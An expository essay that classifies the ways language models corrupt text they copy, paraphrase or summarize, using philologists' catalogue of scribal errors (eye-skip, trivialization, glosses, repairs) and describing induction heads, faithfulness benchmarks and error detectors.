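# How Language Models Corrupt Text They Rewrite or Summarize: A Classification Based on Scribal Copying Errors

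## How scribes' copying errors are classified and how a language model rewrites text

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People use such models to copy, edit, paraphrase and summarize documents, and the models often introduce changes that nobody asked for. Human copyists did the same for as long as books circulated in manuscript. Philologists, who study how old texts reached modern readers, have classified copyists' mistakes for centuries, because the manuscripts of an ancient author disagree and an editor has to decide which wording is original. This branch of philology is called textual criticism.

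In the full text of verse 2:23 of the First Letter of John, whoever denies the Son "hath not the Father", and then "he that acknowledgeth the Son also hath the Father". Some copies have only the first half. Bible Researcher's *Causes of Textual Variation*, a list that follows Bruce Metzger's standard manual *The Text of the New Testament*, classifies this loss as an omission between repeated phrases. The copyist's eye jumped from one "the Father" to the other. Suppose a hospital asks a model to reproduce the instruction "The nurse checks the dose before the infusion, and the doctor signs the chart before the infusion begins", and the model returns "The nurse checks the dose before the infusion begins." The error has the same form. Both shortened texts read smoothly, so a reader who has only the copy has no reason to suspect a gap.

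The text a model works from is its source; philologists call a scribe's source the exemplar. A corruption is a change to the source's content or wording that the task did not permit. Exact copying permits no change, a paraphrase may change the wording, and a summary may also change the length. Faithfulness means agreement with the source, whether or not the source is true. For example, the *Legenda aurea*, a medieval collection of saints' lives, puts the Muslim invasion of Sicily in the year 331, five hundred years too early. Its author seems to have taken the wrong date from older material, so 331 is the original reading. The scribes who corrected it to 831 made their copies more accurate but less faithful to the source.

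### Errors by form and errors by cause

Around 95 CE, the Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian divided faults in writing into addition, omission, substitution and transposition. Aidan Conti still uses these four categories for copying errors in a chapter of Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020). The copyist adds something that is not in the exemplar (the text being copied), leaves something out, replaces one thing with another, or changes the order. The affected text can be as short as a letter or as long as a whole passage.

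Any difference between two texts fits somewhere in this scheme, so the scheme is easy to apply but explains very little. A lexicon entry from the University of Zurich illustrates this with two terms. "Omission" records that words are missing. "Homoeoteleuton", Greek for "like ending", also attributes the gap to the copyist's eye jumping between two words that end alike, so it requires evidence of similar endings on either side of the gap. According to the University of Helsinki's *Error, types of*, critics often use descriptive and causal terms almost interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion.

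In eye-skip, a copyist's eye jumps from one word to the same or a similar word further on, and the text between is omitted. A famous example is in Euripides. Menelaus meets Helen in Egypt, fails to recognize her, and asks whether she is Greek or a native. Her reply begins with the same Greek word as his question, and the whole line vanished from the manuscripts of the play. It survives only because Aristophanes put the exchange into a comedy. The example comes from *The Science of Blunders* (Willis, 2026), a lecture that the Latinist James Willis first gave in 1991. Willis also found that the typescript of the lecture had "from time" instead of "from time to time". Words that are merely similar can cause the same error. In a Latin homily that Conti cites, one manuscript lacks Judas's speech to the priests, apparently because the copyist slid from *et dixit eis* ("and said to them") to *et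 dedit eis* ("and gave them"). On a smaller scale, the same slip produces haplography, in which the copyist writes repeated letters or words only once, as in *defendum* for *defendendum*.

Additions can come from the same slip in reverse, which philologists call dittography. In a manuscript in Paris, a scribe wrote *desideravimus eum* ("we desired him") twice in a row, and a later reader struck out the repetition. Other additions begin as a gloss, an explanatory note. For example, someone writes *calor*, the everyday Latin word for heat, above the rarer *tepor*. According to Willis, the next copyist either mistakes the note for a correction and replaces *tepor* with *calor*, or mistakes it for an omitted word and writes both. *The Canon, Text, and Manuscripts of the New Testament* gives the explanation of how the waters of Bethesda came to heal, at the start of John 5, as an example of an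 added gloss.

Leighton Reynolds and Nigel Wilson illustrate transposition in their manual *Scribes and Scholars* with a letter in which Seneca advises asking the gods for "life and health". The manuscripts have the Latin words in several orders, all grammatical and with the same meaning.

Substitution is the most varied of the four. According to Willis, the most common mistake is to replace a word with another of similar shape, usually a more common one. For example, a modern book on Bath misquotes an eighteenth-century poem about ladies "in conception slow" as "in conception flow", because someone misread the old long *s* as an *f*. The next line correctly has "soon", since "foon" is not an English word. Willis concludes from cases like this that copyists read word by word rather than letter by letter. Latin scribes constantly confused *voluntas* ("will") with *voluptas* ("pleasure"), although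 *n* and *p* look nothing alike, but did not write *noluntas*, even though *n* and *u* were easy to confuse in many medieval hands.

Sometimes a rare word causes the error. In the homily about Judas, one manuscript has "the fiery sword saw me", with the rare word *rumphea* for the sword, and another has "the red fire saw me", with the ordinary adjective *rubens*. The Greek work that the homily translates has the sword. Another text can also interfere. In Horace, a village (*pagus*) rests in the fields beside the idle ox, but one copyist turned the village into a leopard (*pardus*), evidently with Isaiah's leopard and kid in mind. A substitution can also reverse the sense. *Scribal Errors in Ancient Greek and Latin Manuscript Traditions* (Rossini, 2021) gives the example of a copyist of the Greek poet Theognis who wrote that good things come to a man "often" where the poet had "seldom". Such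 reversals are usually called polar errors, and nobody has established how often they occur or what causes them.

Copyists also changed texts on purpose. Of the fourteen kinds of change in the University of Helsinki's *Copying of texts*, the last five involve some intention: repairing an apparent fault, combining several exemplars, modernizing spelling or terminology, abridging, and adding new material. Repairs are the most misleading, because they hide an earlier error. The encyclopedist Martianus Capella wrote that a Spanish province had four seats of justice and named them. A copyist skipped from one ending to a similar one and left out two of the names. A few manuscripts still have the word "four" followed by only two names. In the others, somebody changed "four" to "two" or deleted the number, which made the sentence consistent but still wrong. Editors can reconstruct the error only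 because Martianus took the list from Pliny the Elder, whose manuscripts still have all four names.

Causes overlap more than the catalogue suggests. *Pardus* looks rather like *pagus*, so a misreading and a memory of Isaiah probably both contributed to the error. Rossini quotes the Italian philologist Luciano Canfora, who holds that almost every copying error has a mental component, including those that look purely mechanical. If he is right, a classification by cause can't assign every error to a single class.

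The catalogue has a second weakness, which Paul Maas pointed out in 1927. He complained that collections of errors illustrate types nobody ever doubted, but don't show how common each type is or which types do not occur. They are useful for deciding what to look for in a model's output, but not for predicting which errors will be common there.

### What the copyist does, step by step

*Using Eye Tracking to Examine a Single Word Copying Paradigm* (Laishley, 2017) describes copying from a classroom board as a sequence of taking in the text by eye, forming and holding a mental representation of it, and writing it down. A scribe copying a whole book must also look back at the exemplar, find the place again, and repeat the sequence.

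Misreadings arise at the first step and are more common when the script is unfamiliar to the scribe. They depend on the shapes of letters, so they are evidence about the exemplar. In 1577 Joseph Scaliger used the pattern of errors in the manuscripts of Catullus to infer the style of handwriting in their lost ancestor.

A copyist holding a phrase in mind tends to remember its meaning better than its exact form, so synonyms and changes of word order belong to this stage. New Testament scribes, for instance, exchanged two Greek words for "said", or the prepositions "out of" and "from". Willis thinks that copyists who knew a little Latin did the most damage, since someone who knows none copies letter by letter and someone who knows it perfectly won't write nonsense. But according to the University of Helsinki lexicon, a copyist who understands the text well is more likely to put in a synonym.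 More competent copyists may therefore make fewer absurd errors but more plausible ones.

Many copyists dictated to themselves as they wrote, a habit that the University of Helsinki's *Dictation* calls "internal dictation". They could then write a word by its sound instead of its spelling. In Romans 5:1, some manuscripts read "we have" and others "let us have", which in Greek differ by a short and a long *o*. Neighbouring words can also cause errors. Martin West, in *Textual Criticism and Editorial Technique*, gives the example "an excellent examplic of the rhetoric", where "example" has taken on the ending of "rhetoric".

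Eye-skip happens when the copyist looks back at the exemplar. If the phrase just written occurs twice on the page, the copyist's eye may settle on the wrong occurrence. The copyist then omits the words in between if the eye has landed too far ahead, or repeats them if it has landed too far back.

Most of this is inferred from the finished copies, since nobody can watch a medieval scribe at work. A 2006 experiment that Rossini describes offers some indirect support. The linguist Chiari had twenty people transcribe recordings of Italian television. Substitutions made up 45 percent of their errors. Of the word substitutions, 39 percent left the general meaning intact and another 23 percent preserved it in part. A person who misheard a plural subject as singular often made the verb singular too, which hid the first error. Participants also made the same mistakes independently of each other. Because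 they worked from sound, the experiment can't test eye-skip, but the results fit the idea that people remember the sense and rebuild the wording.

### Why an editor needs the cause

An editor cannot tell which of two manuscripts is right from the form of their differences alone. If one has a sentence that the other lacks, either the first copyist added it or the second omitted it. The editor chooses by asking which reading could more easily have changed into the other.

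Willis made up an English example in which three copies of a melodrama say that the villain Sir Jasper furiously lashed his "horse", his "beast" and his "breast", respectively. "Beast" is probably the original because it explains both other versions. An inattentive copyist could turn it into "breast", and an intelligent one could then correct that absurdity to "horse". "Horse" also makes sense in the story, but it doesn't explain how "breast" arose. A real case is a fragment in which the poet Archilochus calls on Apollo either to "point out" the guilty (*semaine*) or to "afflict" them (*pemaine*). The standard Greek dictionary has about 140 occurrences of the first verb and about 30 of the second. Copyists tend to replace less familiar words with ones they know, so "afflict" is more likely to have become "point out" than the other way round.

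Editors have turned this reasoning into the maxim that the harder reading is preferable, where "harder" means harder for the copyist. The harder reading is only more likely to be correct, so the rule can fail. Melville wrote "coiled fish of the sea", meaning eels, but a later edition introduced the more striking "soiled fish" by mistake, and a Melville scholar defended that phrase for its daring union of cleanliness and filth.

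### How a language model produces text

A language model first splits its input into tokens, such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Each token has a number, and the model uses these numbers to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given all the text so far. The vocabulary may contain a hundred thousand tokens or more. The program then picks either the most probable token or a random one, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

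Copying a long text exactly is hard for a language model because the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the ones before. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.999 at every step and samples each token from its predicted probabilities, it will reproduce 2,000 tokens without error only about 14 percent of the time (0.999^2000 ≈ 0.135). With a probability of 0.9999, it will do so about 82 percent of the time. In practice, the correct token has a probability close to 1 at most steps, and the risk of error is concentrated at the few steps where another token is also likely.

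A mechanism called attention links the output to the source. The context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at once, holds the user's instruction, the source and whatever the model has written so far. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for its current position, and two more lists, a key and a value, for that position and every earlier one. It multiplies the query with each key, number by number, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the list's length, which gives a score for how well the two match. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. The higher a position's weight, the more it influences the prediction. A large model repeats this operation in many parallel components called attention heads and in successive layers. Some of these heads, known as induction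 heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current context and predict the token that followed it.

Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers used in these calculations. In the first phase, developers run the model over an enormous quantity of general text and adjust the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The parameters come to reflect which words are common, which phrases go together and what comes next in often-quoted passages. To turn the model into an assistant, developers then train it on examples of good answers, have people or other models compare alternative answers, and adjust the parameters to make the preferred kind more likely. They also train many recent models on tasks whose results a program can check. All this training rewards faithfulness only if someone compares the answer with the source. A rater who compares two summaries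 without reading the document may well choose the one that reads better.

Every token of a rewritten text therefore depends on both the source in the context window and the parameters learned in training. In exact copying, the source alone should determine the output. A paraphrase or summary has to depart from the source's wording, and nothing in the model's calculation marks where a permitted change becomes a corruption.

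### Where the comparison with a scribe is strained

Martin Worthington applied the philological catalogue of copying errors to Akkadian clay tablets and found that most of it fitted. Ben Brumfield, quoted in Language Hat's *Transcription Errors from the Akkadians to Now*, thinks it also fits the errors of volunteers who transcribe old handwriting on the web, though he bases this on his experience as a transcriber rather than a count of errors. Both groups, like medieval copyists, rely on human eyes, hands and short-term memory.

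A language model shares none of these. It receives typed text as exact token numbers, so a *c* never looks like an *e*, and the errors that let Scaliger identify the handwriting of a lost manuscript have no direct counterpart. (A model that reads a photograph of a page can misread it, but that reading is a separate task that comes before the copying.) The model also doesn't write by hand, so it can't make slips of the pen. A model that can run programs may avoid copying errors altogether by using an ordinary copy command instead of generating a file's text token by token.

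Memory is the more serious difficulty for the comparison. A scribe can substitute a synonym or lose his place because he looks away from the exemplar and for a few seconds relies on memory. A model has the whole source in its context window throughout, but the source can still have too little influence on what it writes. At each step the model has to infer how far through the source it has got, mainly from the words it has just written. If those words occur twice in the source, they match two places, and the model may continue from the wrong one. The model's parameters can also supply a familiar phrase, much as the memory of Isaiah supplied the leopard. Similar errors could therefore come from different mechanisms, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

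Philologists separate scribes' slips from their deliberate changes, though they often can't tell which they are looking at. This distinction doesn't apply well to language models. For a model, it is more useful to ask whether the task permitted the change and whether training made it likely. If competence affects models' errors as it seems to affect scribes' errors, models should mostly introduce real words in grammatical sentences, which a proofreader without the source will miss.

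A model's errors are much easier to study than a scribe's in one respect, because the researcher has the full source. An editor usually has the copies and has to guess at the exemplar. Pairs of a surviving exemplar and its direct copy are rare, as Conti notes in Roelli's handbook, and editors have usually discarded the copy as worthless for reconstructing the text. A researcher studying a model can also run the same task again with one phrase changed. If the model drops a clause between two identical phrases, the researcher can reword one of them and see whether the clause comes back.

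## The classification and what each class must show

Rewording a phrase and running the task again only helps if the researcher can count the errors in both sets of outputs. Counting them requires a rule for which changes are errors and a list of the kinds of error to count separately. The following invented source paragraph contains a repeated phrase, some unusual words, two people who do similar things and a cautious claim, so a model could corrupt it in several ways.

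> The parish drew its water from the cistern below the church until 1911. Ida Marsh tested the water after the flood and found lead in two of nine samples. Her brother Tom tested the water after the drought and found none. The lead may have come from the conduit, which the sexton had limewashed in spring. Except in the vestry, the taps stayed open.

### What the task permits

In exact copying, even a changed comma is a corruption, and models often fail to meet this standard. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) tested three models on copying passages from contracts, and the best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, copied 56 percent of the passages exactly. A passage counts as wrong under this measure whether it lost a comma or a clause.

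In editing, whether a change counts as a corruption depends on the instruction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examined how far models shift the meaning of a draft when they correct its grammar, revise it minimally, complete it or expand it. A new sentence about the flood would be a corruption if the user had asked for a grammar correction, but a user who asks for an expansion wants such additions.

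A paraphrase has to keep the content. It could replace "limewashed" with "whitewashed", but not "sexton" (the person who looks after the church building) with "priest". A translation replaces every word, and two competent translators will choose different replacements for many of them.

A summary may also leave things out, but no general rule sets how much. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had annotators check 192 model-written summaries of conversations between people and an AI assistant. They found that 29.7 percent of the summaries omitted at least one turn other than a greeting, and 73.4 percent omitted at least one detail. Ramnath and colleagues consider it unrealistic to require every detail and conclude that what a summary must include depends on the user.

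Researchers also disagree about additions. Suppose a summary of the parish paragraph adds that lead is poisonous, which is true but not in the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) would accept correct background knowledge if it improves the summary, but notes that researchers had reached no consensus. *FaithBench* (2024) labels such additions "benign" and labels cases on which annotators disagree "questionable". *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) distinguishes statements that contradict the source from other false statements, and the remark about lead is neither. Under the definition used here, the remark is a corruption unless the user allowed background information.

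Even careful readers with the same instructions disagree. Lux, Sappelli and Larson (2020), in *Truth or Error?*, labelled summaries of news articles themselves, and most of their disagreements were about whether a sentence contained an error at all. One summary shortened a football club's fight for "Barclays Premier League survival" to a fight for "survival". Two of the three labellers accepted the phrase because they understood it from background knowledge, and the third marked it as misleading.

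### Separating variation from error in Pali translations

One way to learn what a task permits is to see how much good human versions differ. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, did this for the Pali Canon, the scriptures of Theravada Buddhism. They had four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) translate 1,700 passages into English and compared the results with three established human translations.

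A program first turned each English version into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It averaged the embeddings of the three human versions to get a central point. It then divided the model's distance from that point by the average distance of the human versions from it:

drift = distance(model, centre) / average distance(human versions, centre)

A drift of 1 means the model's translation is about as far from the centre as the human translations are on average. Of the 6,800 model translations, 1,203 had a drift above 1.5. Metzger and colleagues gave these to a panel of three other models instead of counting them as errors. The panel saw the Pali text and the human translations, but not the name of the model that produced each translation.

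The panel sorted the translations by how they would affect a reader. A valid variation is a defensible translation that differs in style, terminology, compression or interpretation. A minor error leaves the main meaning intact, but a careful translator would correct it. A major error would materially mislead someone who had only the translation. By majority vote, the panel judged 865 of the 1,203 translations to be valid variations, 169 to have minor errors and 169 to have major ones.

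Two of the translations show why distance alone is a poor criterion. In one passage, the daughters of Māra, the Buddhist tempter, promise their father that they will snare the Buddha with lust and bring him back under Māra's power. A model wrote "we will bind you", which makes Māra the captive. This major error had a drift of 2.48. Another translation had a drift of 4.67, but the panel and one of the authors judged it valid. Its drift was apparently high because it was unusually terse and used "beg" where the human translators wrote of seeking or going for alms. High drift is still useful for deciding what to check first, since 52 percent of the translations with a drift above 3 had major errors.

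The count of valid variations is probably too high. One author, who has formal training in Pali, labelled a separate sample of 300 translations, and the panel found only about half of the errors this author marked. The errors it missed were mostly minor. Even among 200 translations in that sample with a drift below 1.5, 35 had minor errors and three had major ones.

The method also requires several good human versions of the same text, which hardly anyone has for a contract or a hospital letter. Human versions can depart from the source too. Maynez and colleagues used one-sentence summaries that BBC journalists had written for their own articles. In 77 percent of them, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported by the article, because the journalists had written the sentences as introductions and included extra information.

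### Labels that describe the form of an error

Most of the existing labels come from research on summaries. Maynez and colleagues divided errors into two kinds. Intrinsic errors misrepresent information from the source, and extrinsic errors add information that a reader can't infer from it. One article in their study is about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London and names Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One model called Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic error because the article mentions both Khan and the office. Another called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because the name Nigel doesn't appear in the article. The four systems in the study, all long obsolete, made extrinsic errors in 63 to 72 percent of their summaries and intrinsic errors in 17 to 20 percent.

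Maynez and colleagues suspected that intrinsic errors come from a poor internal representation of the document, and extrinsic ones from a model that writes as if it had no document. They didn't test either idea. A repair method in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) gives a reason for doubt. It replaced names that did not occur in the source with names that did. When it chose the wrong replacement, an extrinsic error became an intrinsic one, even though the cause of the model's original error had not changed.

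*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) draws finer distinctions. Its example source text states that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak.

- A predicate error changes what happened: the agency "rejected" the vaccine.
- An entity error changes who or what was involved: it approved a COVID-19 vaccine.
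- A circumstance error changes the time, place or manner: it approved the vaccine in 2014.
- A coreference error leaves a pronoun with the wrong antecedent or none, such as "they say" where the summary has not mentioned any scientists.
- An out-of-article error adds something new: China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine.

Two more categories cover wrong links between statements and grammar so bad that a sentence loses its meaning. None of the categories covers omission, because the annotators labelled sentences in the summary, where an omitted statement does not appear.

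None of these labels identifies the cause of an error. A model that gives 2014 as the year of approval may have mixed up two dates in the same sentence, or it may have taken the year from its training data. Both are circumstance errors. *InFi-Check* (2026) deliberately creates errors with these labels, for example by swapping entities or by merging sentences to create a coreference error. Being able to create errors this way is not evidence that models make their own errors in the same way.

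The labels can also separate errors that may belong together. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) used an adapted version of the FRANK categories. One summary changed a "likely" compromise of a computer network to a "highly likely" one, and another changed one of four alleged masterminds of an attack to "the" mastermind. Both changes make the claim stronger, but the paper classed the first as a semantic error and the second as unverifiable content. A single label can also cover errors with different causes. Omission was the most common major error in the Pali audit, with 52 of 169 cases. Pali scripture repeats whole formulas, so a model that omitted text may have lost its place between two of them or simply shortened the passage.

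*Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022) uses insertion, deletion and substitution, which are three of Quintilian's four categories under modern names. Lux and colleagues came closer to identifying causes by labelling each error twice, once for its effect on the meaning and once for how the summary had used the article's words. In one summary, a woman who managed a childcare centre became "a nationally-acclaimed education, care and resource provider", which was how the article had described her employer. They labelled this a contradiction that arose from wrongly combining phrases. The second label narrows the possible causes, but the annotators still inferred it from the finished text.

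*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) builds its categories from observed failures instead. ErrorMap gives a model each wrong answer, along with any reference answer and correct answers from other models, and asks it to describe the first major error in a short phrase. ErrorMap then groups these phrases into categories and revises the categories batch by batch. About 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets yielded 17 categories. The second most common was "Missing Required Element", which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found little discussed in earlier work.

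This approach answers Maas's old complaint about collections of errors, because it shows how common each type is. But most of the datasets test tasks such as reasoning, medicine and programming, so the frequencies may not apply to rewriting. Also, no one changed an input to test whether the supposed cause was the real one. The errors found can also depend on who examines the failures. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, derived 20 error patterns from 68 answers to questions about scientific papers. For one of these answers, a model developer noted missing detail, while a scientist also noticed an error in the order of events.

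### Six classes with a trigger and a signature

The classification below starts from scribal errors and gives each class a trigger and a signature. The trigger is the feature of the source, context or instruction that makes the error more likely. The signature is the trace the error leaves in the output. The triggers are hypotheses, because no published scheme seems to apply philologists' whole catalogue of scribal errors to language models.

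| Class | Scribal counterpart | Proposed trigger | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the place | Eye-skip, haplography, dittography | The same or similar words occur more than once in the source | The missing or repeated stretch runs from one occurrence to another |
| Leaving out | Omission without similar words nearby; abridgement | A long source, or a detail on which the main point doesn't depend | A statement, exception or list item is missing, with no repeated words at the gap |
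| Replacing the unfamiliar | Trivialization (a common word for a rare one); harmonization (agreement with a remembered passage) | A rare word or name, or wording close to a well-known phrase | The new wording is more familiar than the old and resembles it in form or meaning |
| Adding | A gloss that a copyist takes into the text | An unexplained name, or a missing date or reason that general knowledge could supply | A statement has no counterpart in the source; it is often an explanation and may be true |
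| Wrong connections | Transposition, but only loosely | Several people, dates or amounts of the same kind close together | The parts come from the source, but the relation between them does not |
| Strengthening or smoothing | Repair of an apparent fault | Cautious wording, exceptions, or statements that seem to conflict | The output is more certain or more consistent than the source |

The parallel with scribal errors is weakest for wrong connections. A scribe who transposes words usually keeps them in the same sentence, often without changing the meaning, as in Seneca's "life and health". A model that summarizes writes new sentences and can attach a fact to the wrong person in them.

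The signatures matter because errors from different classes can look alike. Suppose a model shortens the parish paragraph to "Ida Marsh tested the water after the drought and found none." The missing text runs from one "tested the water after the" to the next, which points to losing the place, even though the error looks like a wrong connection because Ida now has Tom's result. Sometimes two signatures fit equally well. "The lead came from the conduit" leaves out "may" and also strengthens the claim. A researcher needs a rule for such cases before counting, such as assigning every lost "may" to strengthening.

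Repeated rewriting has no row in the table because it can involve all six classes. If someone uses a model's output as the source for the next rewrite, each pass can add errors, and the model no longer has access to the original. One error can also cause another, as when the loss of two names from Martianus Capella's list led later copyists to change the number.

Some scribal errors have no close counterpart in models that receive only text. These are mainly confusions between letters with similar shapes, because tokens have no shapes. *Can the Language of the Collation be Translated* (2022) simulated scribes using a table of letters that people tend to confuse, and after six generations of copying, a line about human rights included the words "borp lree anl equal".

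Errors that depend on the layout of a page are another such group. *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek* (2024) describes a manuscript in which two similar short words stood one just above the other, and the scribe got both wrong, probably because they were so close. A model's input is a single sequence, so words that were one above the other on the page may be far apart in it. The page does affect systems that transcribe images. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026), a study of handwritten text recognition, found that three quarters of the errors in machine transcriptions of papyri were next to another error, and that errors clustered beside lost text.

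### When a class counts as a mechanism

A class is a mechanism if changing its trigger changes its rate more than the rates of the other classes. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model copies the parish paragraph 1,000 times, losing the stretch between the two tests 40 times and dropping "may" 30 times. The researcher then rewrites Tom's test as "checked the supply following the drought", and in another 1,000 copies the model loses the same stretch 5 times and drops "may" 28 times. The first rate has fallen by 88 percent and the second by 7 percent, so the repeated phrase mainly affects the rate of losing the place. The comparison uses percentages because a rare error can't fall by many cases.

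The signature of losing the place includes repeated words, so once the researcher removes the repetition, no gap can have that signature and the rate falls to zero by definition. The researcher therefore has to count how often the same stretch disappears in each version, whatever surrounds it. To test strengthening, the researcher should likewise change something that leaves the error possible, such as the wording of the caution, because deleting "may" from the source would prevent the model from dropping it.

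Two studies have carried out half of this test. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) varied the amount of repetition in strings of a fixed length and found that accuracy fell steadily as repetition increased. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that models which copy random strings accurately fail on repetitive ones. Both studies varied repetition, the proposed trigger for losing the place. But strings of letters contain no cautious claims to strengthen or people to confuse, so neither study could check whether the other classes of error stayed the same.

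The test can also count against the classification. If rewording the repeated phrase reduced errors of losing the place and errors of leaving out by the same proportion, there would be little reason to treat them as separate classes. If a longer source increased all six kinds of error equally, length would be a general difficulty and not the trigger of any one class.

### How the general detectors work

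Philologists can sometimes find an error without the exemplar. *Logion* (2023) searches Greek texts for words that are improbable given the author's other writing. This approach is less promising for a language model's errors, since the model usually writes a word because it is probable in that place. The following methods therefore compare the output with the source.

Alignment matches the two texts piece by piece and lists the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. For the sentence that attributes her brother's result to Ida, it shows a deletion of 17 words, from "flood" to "after the". The last five deleted words match the five before the gap, which is characteristic of losing the place.

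Word-by-word alignment works badly on summaries because most of the wording has changed. A program can instead compare only names, dates and numbers. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) does this with three sets, taken from the source, a human reference summary and the model's output:

added = output − (source ∪ reference)

omitted = reference − output

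Added items appear in the output but in neither the source nor the human summary. Omitted items are those that the human summary kept and the model left out, so the human summary is the standard for what a summary may omit. However, if the model swaps Ida and Tom, both sets stay empty.

An entailment checker is a model that classifies a statement as supported by a source passage, contradicted by it, or neither. Developers train it on pairs of texts with known answers. If the source says the lead "may have come" from the conduit, the checker should reject "The lead came from the conduit". Some checkers assess a whole sentence at once, and others assess each grammatical relation within it. Neither kind detects omissions, so a summary that copies one sentence from the source and drops everything else will pass.

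In question-answering checks, one model writes questions based on the output, such as "Who found lead?", and another answers them from the source. If the source leads to a different answer or contains none, the program flags the output. The result depends on the questions. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a summary in which a coal mine collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The model asked what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer found in the source was also coal, so the nonsensical sentence passed. To find omissions, the model would have to write questions based on the source instead.

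A model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the source, the output and instructions for assessing them. It can use any categories the instructions define. Ramnath and colleagues found that judges detected unsupported content better when the instructions included their list of error types. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the best judge reached a balanced accuracy of 84 percent on summaries chosen because earlier detectors had disagreed about them. Like the model that wrote the output, a judge reads the source through attention, so a passage that misled that model may also mislead the judge.

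## Losing the place among repeated words

Repeated words can make a copyist skip text (eye-skip and haplography) or write it twice (dittography). In the invented hospital instruction, the repeated words are "before the infusion":

> The nurse checks the dose before the infusion, and the doctor signs the chart before the infusion begins.

Jumping from the first "before the infusion" to the second leaves out the clause about the doctor. Jumping back from the second to the first repeats that clause: "The nurse checks the dose before the infusion, and the doctor signs the chart before the infusion, and the doctor signs the chart before the infusion begins."

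A language model can make both jumps because it keeps its place partly by searching for the words it has just written.

### How an induction head finds the next word

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) explains that an induction head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer. This previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about the token there to the numbers stored at the current position. In the hospital sentence, the positions of "begins" and of the comma after the first "infusion" then both store the information that "infusion" came just before them.

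The induction head works in a later layer. When the model has just written "infusion", this head computes a query that matches every position right after an earlier "infusion". It attends to those positions and passes their tokens on to the prediction. If the source contained "infusion" only once, the single match would give the right continuation. Here the comma and "begins" both match, and with equal scores each gets an attention weight of 0.5. If some other part of the model raises the comma's score by 2, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, because a weight is proportional to *e* raised to the score. The head narrows the choice to two tokens, and the model needs other information to choose between them.

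Models rely on induction heads to copy text. When Veitsman and colleagues disabled these heads, the models could no longer copy strings in the normal order, but they could still copy in reverse order almost as well as before. Disabling the heads that fetch the *preceding* token had the opposite effect.

The copy itself adds further matches. By the time the model has written the second "before the infusion", the context window holds three earlier occurrences of "infusion", two in the source and one in the finished part of the copy. Two of the three are followed by a comma. Matching alone would therefore favour a jump back at this point, and each unwanted repetition would add another occurrence, making the next repetition more likely. If so, models should repeat text more often than they skip it, but none of the experiments below counts repetitions and skips separately.

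### Copying by position and copying by context

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* distinguishes two ways of copying. A position-based copier counts words, so after eight words of the hospital sentence it writes the ninth, "and", whatever the words are (ignoring punctuation). A context-based copier searches the original for the last few words it has written and continues with whatever follows them. After "before the infusion", it finds matches at words 6 to 8 and 15 to 17, so it may continue with word 9 or word 18. A longer context removes the ambiguity, since "dose before the infusion" occurs only once. A jump can happen only if the repeated stretch is at least as long as the context the model actually uses.

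Counting suits the architecture badly, although it sounds easier than searching. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which makes the attention score of two tokens depend on their content and the distance between them. An attention head can easily learn to look back a fixed number of positions, but in copying, the right distance changes with the source. If three words of instruction separate the 18-word hospital sentence from its copy, each word is 21 positions before its copy. With a 500-word source and the same instruction, the distance is 503. The model therefore has to compute the distance for each source.

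The same paper proves that copying by position is difficult but possible. No model with a single layer and this kind of position encoding can copy every string of up to five zeros and ones. Two layers are enough for strings up to a length that depends on how large the parameters may be. Large models have dozens of layers, so they could in principle copy by position, but the paper concludes that training leads them to use a different method.

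The direct evidence comes from small models trained for the purpose. After training on random strings of up to 100 zeros and ones, these models copied random strings perfectly but did badly on strings in which one symbol was much more common than the other, so that the same short sequences kept recurring. Another small model, trained on such unbalanced strings, used both methods at once. Some of its attention went to the markers around the source, from which a model can calculate its position, and some went to places with a similar context. In the last layer, attention fell on the correct token but also, at regular intervals, on wrong tokens nearby. The attention of large commercial models was not examined, so the claim that they also mix the two methods is an inference from their errors.

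### Strings made of repeated blocks

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (June 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus on copying strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols. Some of the strings were built by repeatedly taking the string so far, adding a random symbol and writing the string again, so that 0 becomes 010 and then perhaps 0100010. All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy fell with length, often to well below half. The models had similar trouble with a task closer to what a user might want, turning 200 to 500 readings of a periodic signal into a list for a computer program.

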